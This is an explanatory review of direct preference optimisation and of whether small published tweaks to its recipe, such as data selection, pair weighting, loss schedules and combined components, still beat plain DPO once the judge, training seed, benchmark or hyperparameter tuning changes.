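# Whether small changes to a preference-tuning recipe still help when the judge, seed or benchmark changes

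## Preference tuning, recipe tweaks and how a win rate is measured

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model. The model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked better than the other, and shifts towards the kind of answer that people (or another model standing in for them) prefer. Much of the research since 2023 builds on a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

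Researchers have since published dozens of small changes to DPO. A typical paper describes selecting training pairs more carefully, weighting or reordering them, or adjusting the formula that training minimises, and then reports that the model's win rate rose by a few points. The win rate is the share of test prompts on which a judge, itself a language model, prefers the tuned model's answer to a fixed comparison model's, with ties counted as half. The figure often comes from one judge, one benchmark and one training run. For most of these changes, it is still unclear whether the gain would remain with a different judge, benchmark or run.

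### From example answers to preference pairs

A base model has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Developers first turn it into an SFT model through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of good answers to example prompts. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that SFT is limited because the model doesn't learn from incorrect responses.

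Preference tuning trains a model on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, outlines a process in which the SFT model writes two answers to every prompt and people mark the better one. In practice, researchers often reuse a public collection of pairs, and UltraFeedback appears frequently in this literature.

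In the older method, developers first trained a separate reward model on such pairs to score answers, then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can optimise the same objective directly by training the language model on the pairs with an ordinary loss.

### The DPO loss, with one pair worked through

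A language model gives every possible answer a probability. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) expresses this as the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. Because these products are tiny, calculations instead add the logarithms of the token probabilities, which are negative numbers.

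DPO keeps two copies of the model. One is in training; the other, the reference model, is normally the SFT model and stays frozen. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one (for "win" and "lose"), and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset of pairs, $\mathcal{D}$. The model in training gives answer $y$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\theta$ denotes its adjustable parameters, and the frozen reference model gives it the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The chosen answer's log ratio, $\Delta_w=\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$, is how much training has raised its log-probability, and $\Delta_l$ is the same quantity for the rejected answer. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps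 any number to a value between 0 and 1. The parameter $\beta$ scales the preference signal and so controls how far the model moves from the reference.

The formula comes from two assumptions. The first is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of contests, in which the chance that one answer beats another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards. The second is the older objective, which is to maximize reward minus $\beta$ times the drift from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues solved that objective for the reward and got $\beta$ times the log ratio of the tuned model's probability to the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers share the prompt, so that term cancels in the difference, and the formula needs no separate reward model.

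For example, suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −120 and the rejected answer −95. At the first training step, the model is identical to the reference, so both log ratios are zero and the loss on this pair is $-\log\sigma(0)=0.69$. Some steps later, the model gives the two answers −118 and −103. The log ratios are now 2 and −8, a difference of 10. With $\beta=0.1$, the expression inside $\sigma$ is 1, and the loss has fallen to $-\log\sigma(1)=-\log 0.73=0.31$.

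The rejected answer is still far more probable than the chosen one, with a log-probability of −103 against −118. The DPO loss depends only on how much the gap between the two has changed from the reference model, so it would be the same if the chosen answer had fallen to −122 and the rejected one to −107.

Each update pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected one's down, scaled by a factor that measures how wrongly the model still orders the pair. In the example, that factor starts at 0.5 and drops to 0.27. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without it could make the model degenerate. At the same gap of 10, $\beta=0.5$ would bring the factor below 0.01, leaving the pair with almost no effect on further updates, while $\beta=0.01$ would leave it at 0.475, so the pair would keep moving the model away from the reference. Two DPO runs with different values of $\beta$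 can therefore produce quite different models, which matters a good deal when one of them is used as a baseline.

A tweak here means a small change to this recipe with the rest meant to stay fixed, and the plain baseline is the recipe without the tweak. Data selection changes which pairs are in $\mathcal{D}$. Weighting changes how much each pair's term counts in the average. Scheduling changes the timing of training, such as the order in which the pairs arrive or the value of $\beta$ at each step. A loss change alters the formula inside the average. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, write the general case as $f(\beta\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the difference between the two log ratios (10 in the example) and DPO is the choice $f(z)=-\log\sigma(z)$. Some loss changes alter more than $f$. SimPO, which is often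 compared with DPO, drops the reference model, divides each log-probability by the answer's length and sets a fixed target margin between the two results.

### From an answer to a win rate

AlpacaEval 2 is a benchmark of 805 prompts meant to resemble what users typed into an early public chatbot demo. The sample prompt on EvalScope's *AlpacaEval2.0* page asks for the names of famous actors who started their careers on Broadway. GPT-4 Turbo, the comparison model, answered it once with a numbered list that begins with Sarah Jessica Parker, and every tested model's answer is compared with that same answer.

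Suppose a newly tuned model replies with five names and a line about each. The judge, which by default is GPT-4 Turbo again, receives the prompt and both answers. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, the software shuffles the order of the answers, because judges tend to favour a position, and asks for a single token naming the better one. It then reads the probability the judge gave each of the two possible tokens. If the new model's token got 0.3, this prompt contributes 0.3 to the total. Two identical answers would contribute 0.5. The win rate is the mean over all 805 prompts, times 100.

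A two-point gain could thus come from about sixteen prompts changing from a full loss to a full win, or from a shift of 0.02 on every prompt, and the overall win rate would be the same. The leaderboard also reports a length-controlled win rate, which uses regression to estimate what the result would be if both answers were equally long. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced this measure.

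Two other benchmarks recur in papers on preference tuning. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, set out the original procedures side by side, and they differ at nearly every step:

| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard (first version) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 805, one turn each | 500, one turn each | 80, two turns each |
| Comparison model | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4, March 2023 version | none in the usual mode |
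| Original judge | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 |
| Judge's output | one token, read as a probability | five-level verdict | grade out of 10 |
| Score | mean probability of winning | win rate from a fitted Bradley–Terry model | mean of 160 grades |

Arena-Hard uses deliberately harder prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 user queries from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models. They sorted the queries into 4,000 topics, had GPT-4 Turbo check each query for seven qualities such as specificity and domain knowledge, removed the low-scoring ones, and drew two prompts from each of 250 topics, for 500 prompts in total. The resulting set leans towards technical problem-solving. The judge writes its own solution before comparing answers, and it judges each pair in both orders,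 which makes 1,000 judgments per model. Strong preferences count for more than slight ones. A later version has 750 prompts and uses different comparison models and judges, so an "Arena-Hard score" reported without a version may refer to either.

In its usual form, MT-Bench has a judge grade each turn of a conversation separately, without seeing a rival answer, so it does not produce a win rate. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, wrote ten two-turn questions by hand in each of eight categories. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Zheng and colleagues expected single-answer grades to change more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes, and thought the grades might not reflect subtle differences between two models, which is a drawback when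 testing small tweaks.

### What can change between two reports of the "same" gain

Two papers may both report that a certain tweak beats DPO and have run rather different experiments. At least seven things can differ.

- Tuning effort. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for the methods they compared. A paper that searches this hard for its own tweak, and copies DPO's settings from an earlier publication, compares a tuned method with an untuned one.
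- The training seed, the number that fixes random choices in a run, such as the order of the data. Few papers vary it, and varying it can fail silently: Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, discovered after the fact that a software fault had made runs with different seeds identical.
- The judge. Companies can update or retire a closed model, and the old score then becomes impossible to reproduce.
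- The judge's instructions. The same model can give a one-token verdict, a five-level verdict or two scores out of ten. Lushtaku and colleagues use the last of these, and warn that their numbers are not comparable with the published leaderboards.
- The prompts, everyday questions in one benchmark and programming problems in another.
- Answer length. In *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026), SimPO trails DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 37.7% to 39.5% in raw win rate and leads it by 44.0% to 41.8% once length is controlled, with the same Llama-3 model, the same answers and the same judge.
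- The model and the dataset. A tweak that helped an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback has so far helped one model on one dataset.

A gain *survives* a change if, after one stated thing has changed, it keeps its sign and its uncertainty interval excludes zero. This interval must be for the difference between the tweak and the plain baseline, because separate intervals around the two win rates are not enough to decide whether the gain survives. A gain can shrink and still survive. Each claim of survival also has to name the change, since a gain can survive a change of judge but disappear under a new training seed. A gain that fails to survive is not necessarily zero, because with few prompts or few runs the interval may be too wide to tell.

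### Large steps and small steps

Papers on preference tuning usually report the SFT model, plain DPO and DPO with the new tweak in one table. The improvement from the SFT model to DPO is much larger than the improvement from adding the tweak, but readers can miss this difference if they read the table as a single progression.

Lu and colleagues had GPT-4 propose new loss functions, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with about 100 of them, and singled out one that they named DiscoPOP. On AlpacaEval 2, with the SFT model's answers as the comparison, plain DPO reached a win rate of 78.7%, almost 29 points above an even contest. DiscoPOP reached 79.3%, only 0.6 points more. With GPT-4 as the comparison, the gap is larger, 13.2% against 11.2% for DPO, but each figure has a standard error of about one point. If the two are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from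 roughly −0.8 to 4.7 points, though a prompt-by-prompt comparison could narrow it. DiscoPOP's clearest gain is in the length-controlled win rate against the SFT model, 65.2% compared with 63.3% for DPO, where the standard errors are only 0.3 points.

Lu and colleagues also scored the DPO model that Hugging Face had already released, which was trained with nominally the same recipe. Its length-controlled win rate against the SFT model was 59.9%. The two plain DPO models therefore differed by 3.5 points, nearly twice the difference between the new loss and the old one.

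*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) shows the same pattern of a large, clear gain from preference tuning and a small, uncertain one from changing the recipe. DPO improves on the SFT version of Mistral-7B on all five reported scores, while SimPO beats DPO on four and loses on the fifth. Li measured accuracy on school mathematics problems, which needs no judge, and put the effect of model size at around 50 points and that of the loss function at around 1. Those runs started from instruction-tuned models, so they are weak evidence about the larger gain, but they suggest how small the effect of changing the loss function can be.

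Judges are also least reliable when two models are close in quality. When Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with human votes, leaving out ties, agreement was near 100% for pairs of models far apart in quality and fell to about 70% for pairs close together. A model trained with a tweaked recipe is usually close in quality to its baseline, so a judge's good record on large differences is weak evidence that it judges small ones well.

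## The case that the gains are real

Plain DPO trains on every preference pair, weights each pair's loss equally and uses the same loss throughout training. Researchers who propose tweaks usually argue that one of these choices does harm. Their case is strongest when they measure that harm separately from the win rate and then show that removing it improves several models.

### Leaving pairs out

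In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) start from errors in the labels. Suppose one answer deserves a reward 2 points higher than the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it should win 88% of the time. Now suppose the labeller is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate the difference by 1.5 points. The better answer then wins 97% of the time when the difference is overestimated and 62% when it is underestimated, or about 80% on average. A model that fits those labels learns a difference of roughly 1.4 instead of 2. Deng and colleagues call this parameter shrinkage, because the noise pulls what the model learns towards zero.

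Their remedy is to keep only pairs with a large margin, the estimated difference in reward between the two answers. Noise seldom reverses the label on such a pair. The filter also tends to select pairs where the noise happened to favour the label, which pushes the learned difference back up. The difference can then become too large, so they advise early stopping or some other restraint on training.

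They estimate the margin in two ways. The external margin is the difference between the scores that a separate reward model gives the two answers. For the implicit margin, they train a small Llama model with DPO on 2,000 random pairs and take the difference between the two log ratios, $\Delta_w-\Delta_l$. The two estimates correlate only weakly on UltraFeedback, so neither can stand in for the other. Deng and colleagues rescale each margin to a number between 0 and 1, treat the results $p_1$ and $p_2$ as independent probabilities that the label is right, and combine them:

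$$P=\frac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

A pair with 0.7 from both sources gets a $P$ of 0.84, while a pair with 0.9 from one and 0.2 from the other gets 0.69. The pair with moderate support from both sources therefore ranks higher than the pair with strong support from only one. The method, called BeeS, trains on the pairs with the highest $P$.

The main experiments kept about 6,000 of 60,000 pairs and trained for two epochs (passes through the data) with $\beta=0.1$. With GPT-4 as the judge, both the raw and the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were higher than with the full dataset in all seven combinations of model and data. The paper summarizes the improvement as 3 to 8 points, but that range matches the larger of the two gains in each combination. The length-controlled gains alone run from 0.2 points for Qwen-2.5-14B to 8.0 for Mistral-7B, and four of the seven are below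 2.5. Each figure comes from one training run, which the paper's checklist justifies by calling such experiments "typically costly and relatively robust".

Deng and colleagues also tried the filter in iterative DPO, where the model writes new answers in every round. After three rounds, keeping 5,000 of each round's 20,000 pairs raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 44.5% to 48.5%. For the base version of the model, the filter lowered the score slightly in the first round but raised it 3.3 points by the third.

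Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, also discard pairs, but because they think some are too hard for the model to learn from. To find them, they split the dataset into random halves, train a DPO model on each half, and compute its loss on each pair in the other half. They do this for three splits, which gives six models and three losses per pair, and average the three losses into a validation loss. A value above 0.69, the starting loss in the earlier worked example, generally means that training on other pairs moved the models towards the rejected answer. Their method, Selective DPO, trains on the half of the pairs with the lowest validation loss, from easiest to hardest.

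The reported gains are large. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate rises from 15.1% with plain DPO to 27.1% for Mistral-7B, and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B. For the same two models, Arena-Hard scores rise by 6.6 and 8.2 points, and MT-Bench scores by 0.1 and 0.3 out of 10.

Two details weaken the AlpacaEval figures. Gao and colleagues took DPO's scores from the SimPO paper but searched five learning rates for their own method. They also chose to keep half the data after looking at curves for AlpacaEval's own 805 prompts, scored by the reward model ArmoRM. They didn't use Arena-Hard to make that choice, so the gains on it are stronger evidence.

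The curves are in some ways more convincing than the headline table. They cover four models and two datasets, with three training seeds each. Gao and colleagues tuned the learning rate for plain DPO and then reused it for the selected data, so any advantage from tuning favored the baseline. The models still did better when trained on easy pairs alone, and when they were trained on easy pairs first, their performance fell once training reached the hard ones.

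The two selection rules are more alike than their explanations suggest. The DPO loss on a pair falls as its implicit margin grows, so both teams keep pairs on which a trained model already agrees with the label, though they disagree about why this helps.

Gao and colleagues found that reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs did not prevent the drop in performance, which counts against simple mislabelling. They then trained Qwen models of three sizes, with ten runs per size. The best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for the 14-billion one, as one would expect if larger models can use harder pairs. Deng and colleagues' results also give some support to this idea, since the length-controlled gain was 6.5 points for Qwen-2.5-7B and only 0.2 for the 14B model. Deng and colleagues' own explanation remains possible, though, because reversing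 labels would not fix noise that makes a preference less clear without reversing it.

Filtering for large margins may also help for a simpler reason. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that the quality of the chosen answers matters most for DPO, and a filter that selects pairs with large margins will often select better chosen answers too. The gain would then be real, but sorting pairs by the quality of the chosen answer might produce much of it.

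### Weighting pairs

In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) proposed adjusting $\beta$ to suit the data in each batch (the group of pairs used for one update). They first trained a small model, Pythia-1.4B, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, where the two answers in a pair are often close in quality. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 42% to 33%. When they replaced the rejected answers with ones from an SFT model, which widened the gap in quality, a higher $\beta$ tended to help. If the best $\beta$ depends on the size of that gap, no fixed value suits a dataset that mixes close and wide pairs.

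Their formula is

$$\beta_{\text{batch}}=\big[1+\alpha(\bar M-M_0)\big]\beta_0$$

where $\bar M$ is the batch's average implicit margin, scaled by the usual $\beta_0$, $M_0$ is a running average over earlier batches, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. With $\beta_0=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, a batch whose margin is 0.6 above the running average gets $\beta=0.13$. Wu and colleagues warn that a separate $\beta$ for each pair can make training unstable. They also added a filter that favours pairs with margins near the average, because very large margins teach the model little and very negative ones may be labelling errors.

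The β-DPO paper reported improvements of more than 10% on Pythia models with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged each answer against the dataset's chosen answer. Deng and colleagues later ran β-DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that it mainly improved the length-controlled win rate, though by less than their own method did.

Wu and colleagues regard close pairs as the informative ones and let them change the model more, but selection methods that keep only large-margin pairs discard many of them. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues describe the published findings on this point as contradictory. Deng and colleagues got conflicting results from a single rule, which picks pairs with very similar answers. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with pairs built from that model's own answers, training on the selected pairs gave a length-controlled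 win rate 2.6 points higher than training on the full dataset. For the base model, with the same pairs, it was 8.8 points lower. So a selection rule can raise a score in one setting even if the general theory behind it is wrong.

*WPO* (2024) multiplies each preference pair's loss by a weight that is larger when the current model is more likely to produce the two answers. Plain DPO weights all pairs equally, including those the model would almost never produce. The weights are derived from a hypothetical dataset in which the current model writes both answers and the recorded preferences supply the labels. Training on that dataset amounts to training on the original pairs with the weighted loss. The method therefore imitates learning from the model's own output without generating any.

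Unusually, other teams have also tried this change and reported gains. Gao and colleagues ran the released code on Llama-3-8B, with some learning-rate tuning, and got a length-controlled win rate of 23.1%, compared with 18.2% for DPO, a figure they took from another source. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also reports a consistent improvement over DPO.

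However, the same paper identifies a flaw in the theory. The weight corrects the mismatch exactly only if the SFT model gives every answer the same probability, which no useful language model does, so the gain is better supported than the explanation for it.

### Changing the recipe during training

Researchers began applying curriculum learning, which presents examples from easy to hard, to DPO in 2024, with mixed results. According to Gao and colleagues, Pattnaik and colleagues reported gains with Curry-DPO, but they also used several candidate pairs per prompt and an iterative reference model, so the order of the pairs was only one of their changes. Kim and Lee found no clear benefit from sorting by prompt length or attention scores. Gao and colleagues got similar results whether they sorted or shuffled the easy pairs, which suggests that the benefit of Selective DPO comes mainly from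 leaving out the harder pairs.

A more recent method changes how DPO uses the pairs over time but leaves their order alone. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, split the DPO update into a part that raises the chosen answer's probability and a part that lowers the rejected answer's. They collected the finished model's answers to held-out prompts, then went back through saved checkpoints to measure whether each part was making those answers more likely. To do this, they took the dot product of that part's gradient and the gradient for the final answers.

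On prompts from the training distribution, the raising part did most of the work. On related prompts from another dataset, it led early in training and the lowering part took over later. Their schedule follows this pattern:

$$\mathcal{L}=2(1-\lambda_t)\,\mathcal{L}^{+}+2\lambda_t\,\mathcal{L}^{-}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}^{+}$ is the raising part, $\mathcal{L}^{-}$ is the lowering part, and $\lambda_t$ increases linearly from 0 to 1 between two chosen training steps. Fixing $\lambda_t$ at one half gives plain DPO.

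Wang and colleagues tested the schedule on Pythia-2.8B, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3-8B, training each on UltraFeedback with three seeds. GPT-5.5 compared the answers to AlpacaEval's prompts with the SFT model's answers, and the average win rate rose for all three models. The researchers chose the schedules and checkpoints on held-out UltraFeedback prompts, without using AlpacaEval scores.

They also reported results for schedules they did not select. On Qwen3-1.7B, plain DPO won 72.1% of comparisons, while the alternative schedules won 83.6% to 87.9%. On Llama-3-8B, plain DPO won 67.1% and the alternatives won 69.5% to 77.5%. These results are hard to attribute to one lucky setting or to picking the best test score. The gain on Llama still varied widely, from 2.4 to 10.4 points depending on the schedule. None of these win rates are corrected for length, so longer answers could account for part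 of the difference.

The schedule they selected for Qwen3-1.7B also doesn't fit well with another of their experiments. It uses only the raising part for the first 100 steps and only the lowering part after step 200, but in that experiment, using the raising part alone early in training lowered the win rate, and so did using the lowering part alone late in training. The early test looked at models partway through training, so a slow start might still lead to a better finish. Even so, nobody could have worked out this schedule from those tests alone.

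### Combining components

If several tweaks fix different faults, they should help more together than apart. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, tested this idea by sorting more than ten DPO variants into seven components:

- dividing log-probabilities by answer length
- changing the function applied to the difference
- adding a fixed margin
- changing the reference model
- scaling each pair by the model's uncertainty
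- resampling the training answers
- adding an SFT loss

In one study, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on its own answers to UltraFeedback prompts, with ArmoRM selecting the best and worst of five answers to each prompt. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3-70B both judged the trained model's outputs on AlpacaEval 2.

Length division, a mixed reference and uncertainty scaling made it into the final loss. Write $\ell$ for an answer's log-probability per token under the model in training and $\ell^{\text{ref}}$ for the same quantity under the reference model. The loss on a pair is then

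$$-\log\sigma\Big(\phi(x)\big[\beta(\ell_w-\ell_l)-\alpha\beta(\ell_w^{\text{ref}}-\ell_l^{\text{ref}})-(1-\alpha)\gamma\big]\Big)$$

The factor $\phi(x)$ is larger when the reference model is more certain about the tokens in the two answers. The parameter $\alpha$ controls the mix of the reference model and a fixed margin $\gamma$. If $\phi(x)$ is 1, $\alpha=1$ gives length-normalized DPO and $\alpha=0$ gives SimPO.

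Zhao and colleagues added the components one at a time and measured the length-controlled win rate with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The rate rose from 41.9% for DPO to 44.3% with length division, 47.5% with the mixed reference, 48.5% after a change to the learning-rate warm-up, and 51.7% with uncertainty scaling. They then removed components from the finished recipe. The rate fell to 45.7% without length division, 48.5% without uncertainty scaling, and 50.5% without the mixed reference.

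These ablations (runs that leave out one component) make it unlikely that a single component produced the whole gain. The total gain is also too large to be explained by the choice of prompts. Assuming the two scores are independent, their standard errors give a 95% interval of about 7.6 to 11.9 points for the full improvement. That interval does not account for differences between training runs.

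The evidence for individual components is much weaker. Removing the mixed reference lowers the score by 1.1 points, but the interval for that drop runs from about −1.0 to 3.3, and under the Llama judge removing it raised the score slightly. When each component is added alone to plain DPO, length division raises the score by 2.4 points, while the mixed reference lowers it by 1.7 and uncertainty scaling lowers it by 0.7. Those effects sum to roughly zero, while the full recipe gains 9.8 points.

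Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the components interact and say they cannot explain why. The interaction may be real, but they chose the components based on their AlpacaEval 2 results and tuned each new component's settings while holding the others fixed. Such a search can accumulate lucky results from one step to the next. When they tuned DPO further, its score rose to 43.7% and the gain over it shrank to 8.0 points. Under the Llama judge, the gain over this stronger baseline was 3.8 points.

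### What agreement, length control and mechanism rule out

The table below includes only scores that can be compared with a plain DPO result. The percentages in the last row are measured against the SFT model's answers, so they are not on the same scale as the others.

| Source | Tweak and model | Measure | Plain DPO | With tweak | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | BeeS, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, own answers | length-controlled | 32.3% | 36.4% | one |
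| Deng and colleagues | BeeS, Qwen-2.5-14B | length-controlled | 50.0% | 50.2% | one |
| Gao and colleagues | Selective DPO, Llama-3-8B | length-controlled | 18.2% | 24.9% | single score given |
| Gao and colleagues | WPO, Llama-3-8B | length-controlled | 18.2% | 23.1% | single score given |
| Zhao and colleagues | RainbowPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | length-controlled | 43.7% | 51.7% | single score given |
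| Wang and colleagues | unselected schedules, Llama-3-8B | raw, against SFT model | 67.1% | 69.5–77.5% | three seeds |

Readers probably find agreement across models the most persuasive argument. If each of the seven BeeS comparisons were a fair coin toss, all seven would favour the tweak only once in 128 tries, so a single lucky run can't explain the pattern. A shared cause still could, because the comparisons use the same prompts and judge. The same $\beta$ and learning rate may also suit 6,000 pairs better than 60,000, which would weaken every full-data baseline, and adding more models would not reveal this. Comparisons under equal tuning and against random subsets address the problem more directly.

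Gao and colleagues used three benchmarks, which makes it less likely that the gains depend on one set of prompts. But GPT-4 models scored all three, so the results are weaker evidence that the gains would hold under a different judge.

Longer answers are unlikely to explain most of the gains. Selective DPO does produce longer answers, as Gao and colleagues concede, but its gains on AlpacaEval 2 only fall from 16.4 and 9.8 points to 12.0 and 6.7 after controlling for length. With RainbowPO, answers became shorter, from an average length of 2,169 to 1,878. In both cases, the judge may also be rewarding other features of style.

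An explanation of why a tweak works is most useful when it leads to a prediction that someone can check without the original benchmark. One example is the link Gao and colleagues found between model size and the best share of data. Their account also implies that Selective DPO should do some damage, because it removes the hardest pairs, many of which involve mathematics.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with checkable answers, Selective DPO scored below plain DPO for all four models. The drop was small for Gemma-2-9B and severe for Mistral-7B, from 30.4% to 14.5%. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised Mistral's score to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the loss to correct answers in the wrong format, so the drop doesn't measure only lost mathematical ability. It is still useful evidence that the choice of pairs changes the model's behaviour, because GSM8K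 needs no judge and the drop appeared where their explanation predicted it would.

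## The case that the gains come from unequal tuning and picking the best result

Sceptics argue that a recipe's score depends heavily on its settings, that researchers tune a new method more than the baseline, and that they then publish the best of many noisy results. If all of that is true, a change that has no real effect will usually seem to beat plain DPO by a few points, even when every win rate is reported accurately.

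### How far settings alone can move a score

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained only plain DPO models, varying β and the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model. No tweak to the method could therefore account for the differences they found.

They fine-tuned five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on the same example answers. They then ran DPO on each for one epoch, using 258,622 pairs from the public dataset Dolci-Instruct-DPO. For every model size, they tried the same nine combinations of learning rate (1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶) and β (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04). They added more combinations where the best results seemed to lie, for a total of 10 to 18 per size, and kept everything else fixed, including the training seed. They scored the models on four chat benchmarks that use a judge and seven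 tests that don't.

For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst of 16 combinations of settings were about 295 Elo points apart. Elo is a rating scale on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so the best version would beat the worst about 84.5% of the time. The whole gain from DPO over the SFT model was 176 points, or a 73.3% chance of winning, and the worst settings left the model below the SFT model. A tweak that beats its baseline in 52% of comparisons is only 14 Elo points ahead.

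The 295-point gap overstates what a careless baseline would usually lose. The 16 combinations include learning rates up to 8 × 10⁻⁶, while the setting that did best on the chat benchmarks used 4 × 10⁻⁷ and was not among the 16. Each setting also had only one training run, so some of the gap could be noise. If the settings made no difference, the best and worst of 16 runs would still differ by about 3.5 standard deviations on average, so noise alone would need a standard deviation of about 84 Elo points to explain the result. Judging noise is unlikely to be that large, since a second judge ranked the nine shared settings almost identically. Nobody measured how much the score would change with another training seed.

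Choosing settings on held-out preference pairs keeps the benchmark out of the tuning, but it can select poor settings. Mahadik and colleagues picked the setting with the lowest DPO loss on 1,300 held-out pairs. On a scale where 0 is the best available setting and 1 the worst, these choices averaged 0.62 on the chat benchmarks. At 0.6 billion parameters, the method picked the worst setting. A baseline tuned this way can therefore be poor, and researchers who want a high score have a good reason to tune on the benchmark itself. Copying settings from an earlier paper is no safer, because the best settings changed with model size and dataset.

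### Who gets the tuning

Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) write in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* that researchers commonly search many settings for a new method, then compare its best version with a baseline left at its defaults. Gorbatovski and colleagues likewise write that researchers usually test preference-tuning algorithms with different training recipes. Both teams work in the field, but neither counted papers to measure how common these practices are.

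Selective DPO's headline comparison fits the unequal-tuning explanation because it uses borrowed DPO scores. Unequal tuning also accounted for part of RainbowPO's gain, but most of it remained once plain DPO was better tuned.

Training stages can also be unequal. ORPO adds a preference term to the supervised loss and trains the base model in one stage, with no separate SFT model. Gorbatovski and colleagues ran it this way on Llama-3.1-8B, using UltraFeedback throughout, and got a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2. DPO, which started from an SFT model, got 23.4%. When they applied the same ORPO preference term to an SFT model, the win rate rose to 24.1%, slightly above DPO's.

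ORPO also has no β in its original form. The team added one, and tuning it raised the length-controlled win rate by 3.5 points in their main set-up. The gain was 8.3 points for ASFT, a related one-stage method. These gains are as large as many that researchers have credited to a new loss.

The same problem affects comparisons that use one β for every method, though these can look fair. Gorbatovski and colleagues make this criticism of *Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi et al., 2025), an earlier comparison of DPO variants that also covered only one model scale. The best β for Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0.0003 for one loss to 1.0 for another, so a ranking at any single β partly reflects which losses suit that value.

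The expense of tuning a baseline doesn't justify leaving it out. Mahadik and colleagues used a total of 169 hours of H100 GPU time to train an 8-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback with nine DPO settings. About 30% of the way through training, the settings' ranking on the chat benchmarks had a correlation of 0.67 with their final ranking, so a researcher could drop the weakest settings early.

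### The best of many noisy runs

Suppose neither a tweak nor any of the settings a researcher tries with it has an effect. Every run has the same true win rate, but the measured scores vary around it with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The researcher trains 20 versions and reports the best.

If the noise is normally distributed and independent between runs, the best of $n$ runs exceeds the true score on average by

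$$s\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $\varphi$ is the standard normal density, and $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal value falls below $z$. The factor $\Phi(z)^{n-1}$ is the chance that all the other runs score lower. For 20 runs the integral is 1.87, and multiplying by 1.5 gives 2.8 points.

If the tweak has no effect, the best of 20 runs with it still has a 20 in 21 chance, about 95%, of beating a baseline trained once, because each of the 21 runs is equally likely to come first.

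| Versions of the tweak tried | Average inflation of the best score | Chance of beating one baseline run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50% |
| 5 | 1.7 | 83% |
| 10 | 2.3 | 91% |
| 20 | 2.8 | 95% |
| 100 | 3.8 | 99% |

If the baseline gets five tries and the tweak gets 20, the average false gain falls to 1.1 points, but the tweak still scores higher 80% of the time. With 20 tries each, the average false gain is zero. The usual standard error does not correct for picking the best result, because it assumes the score was not chosen for being high.

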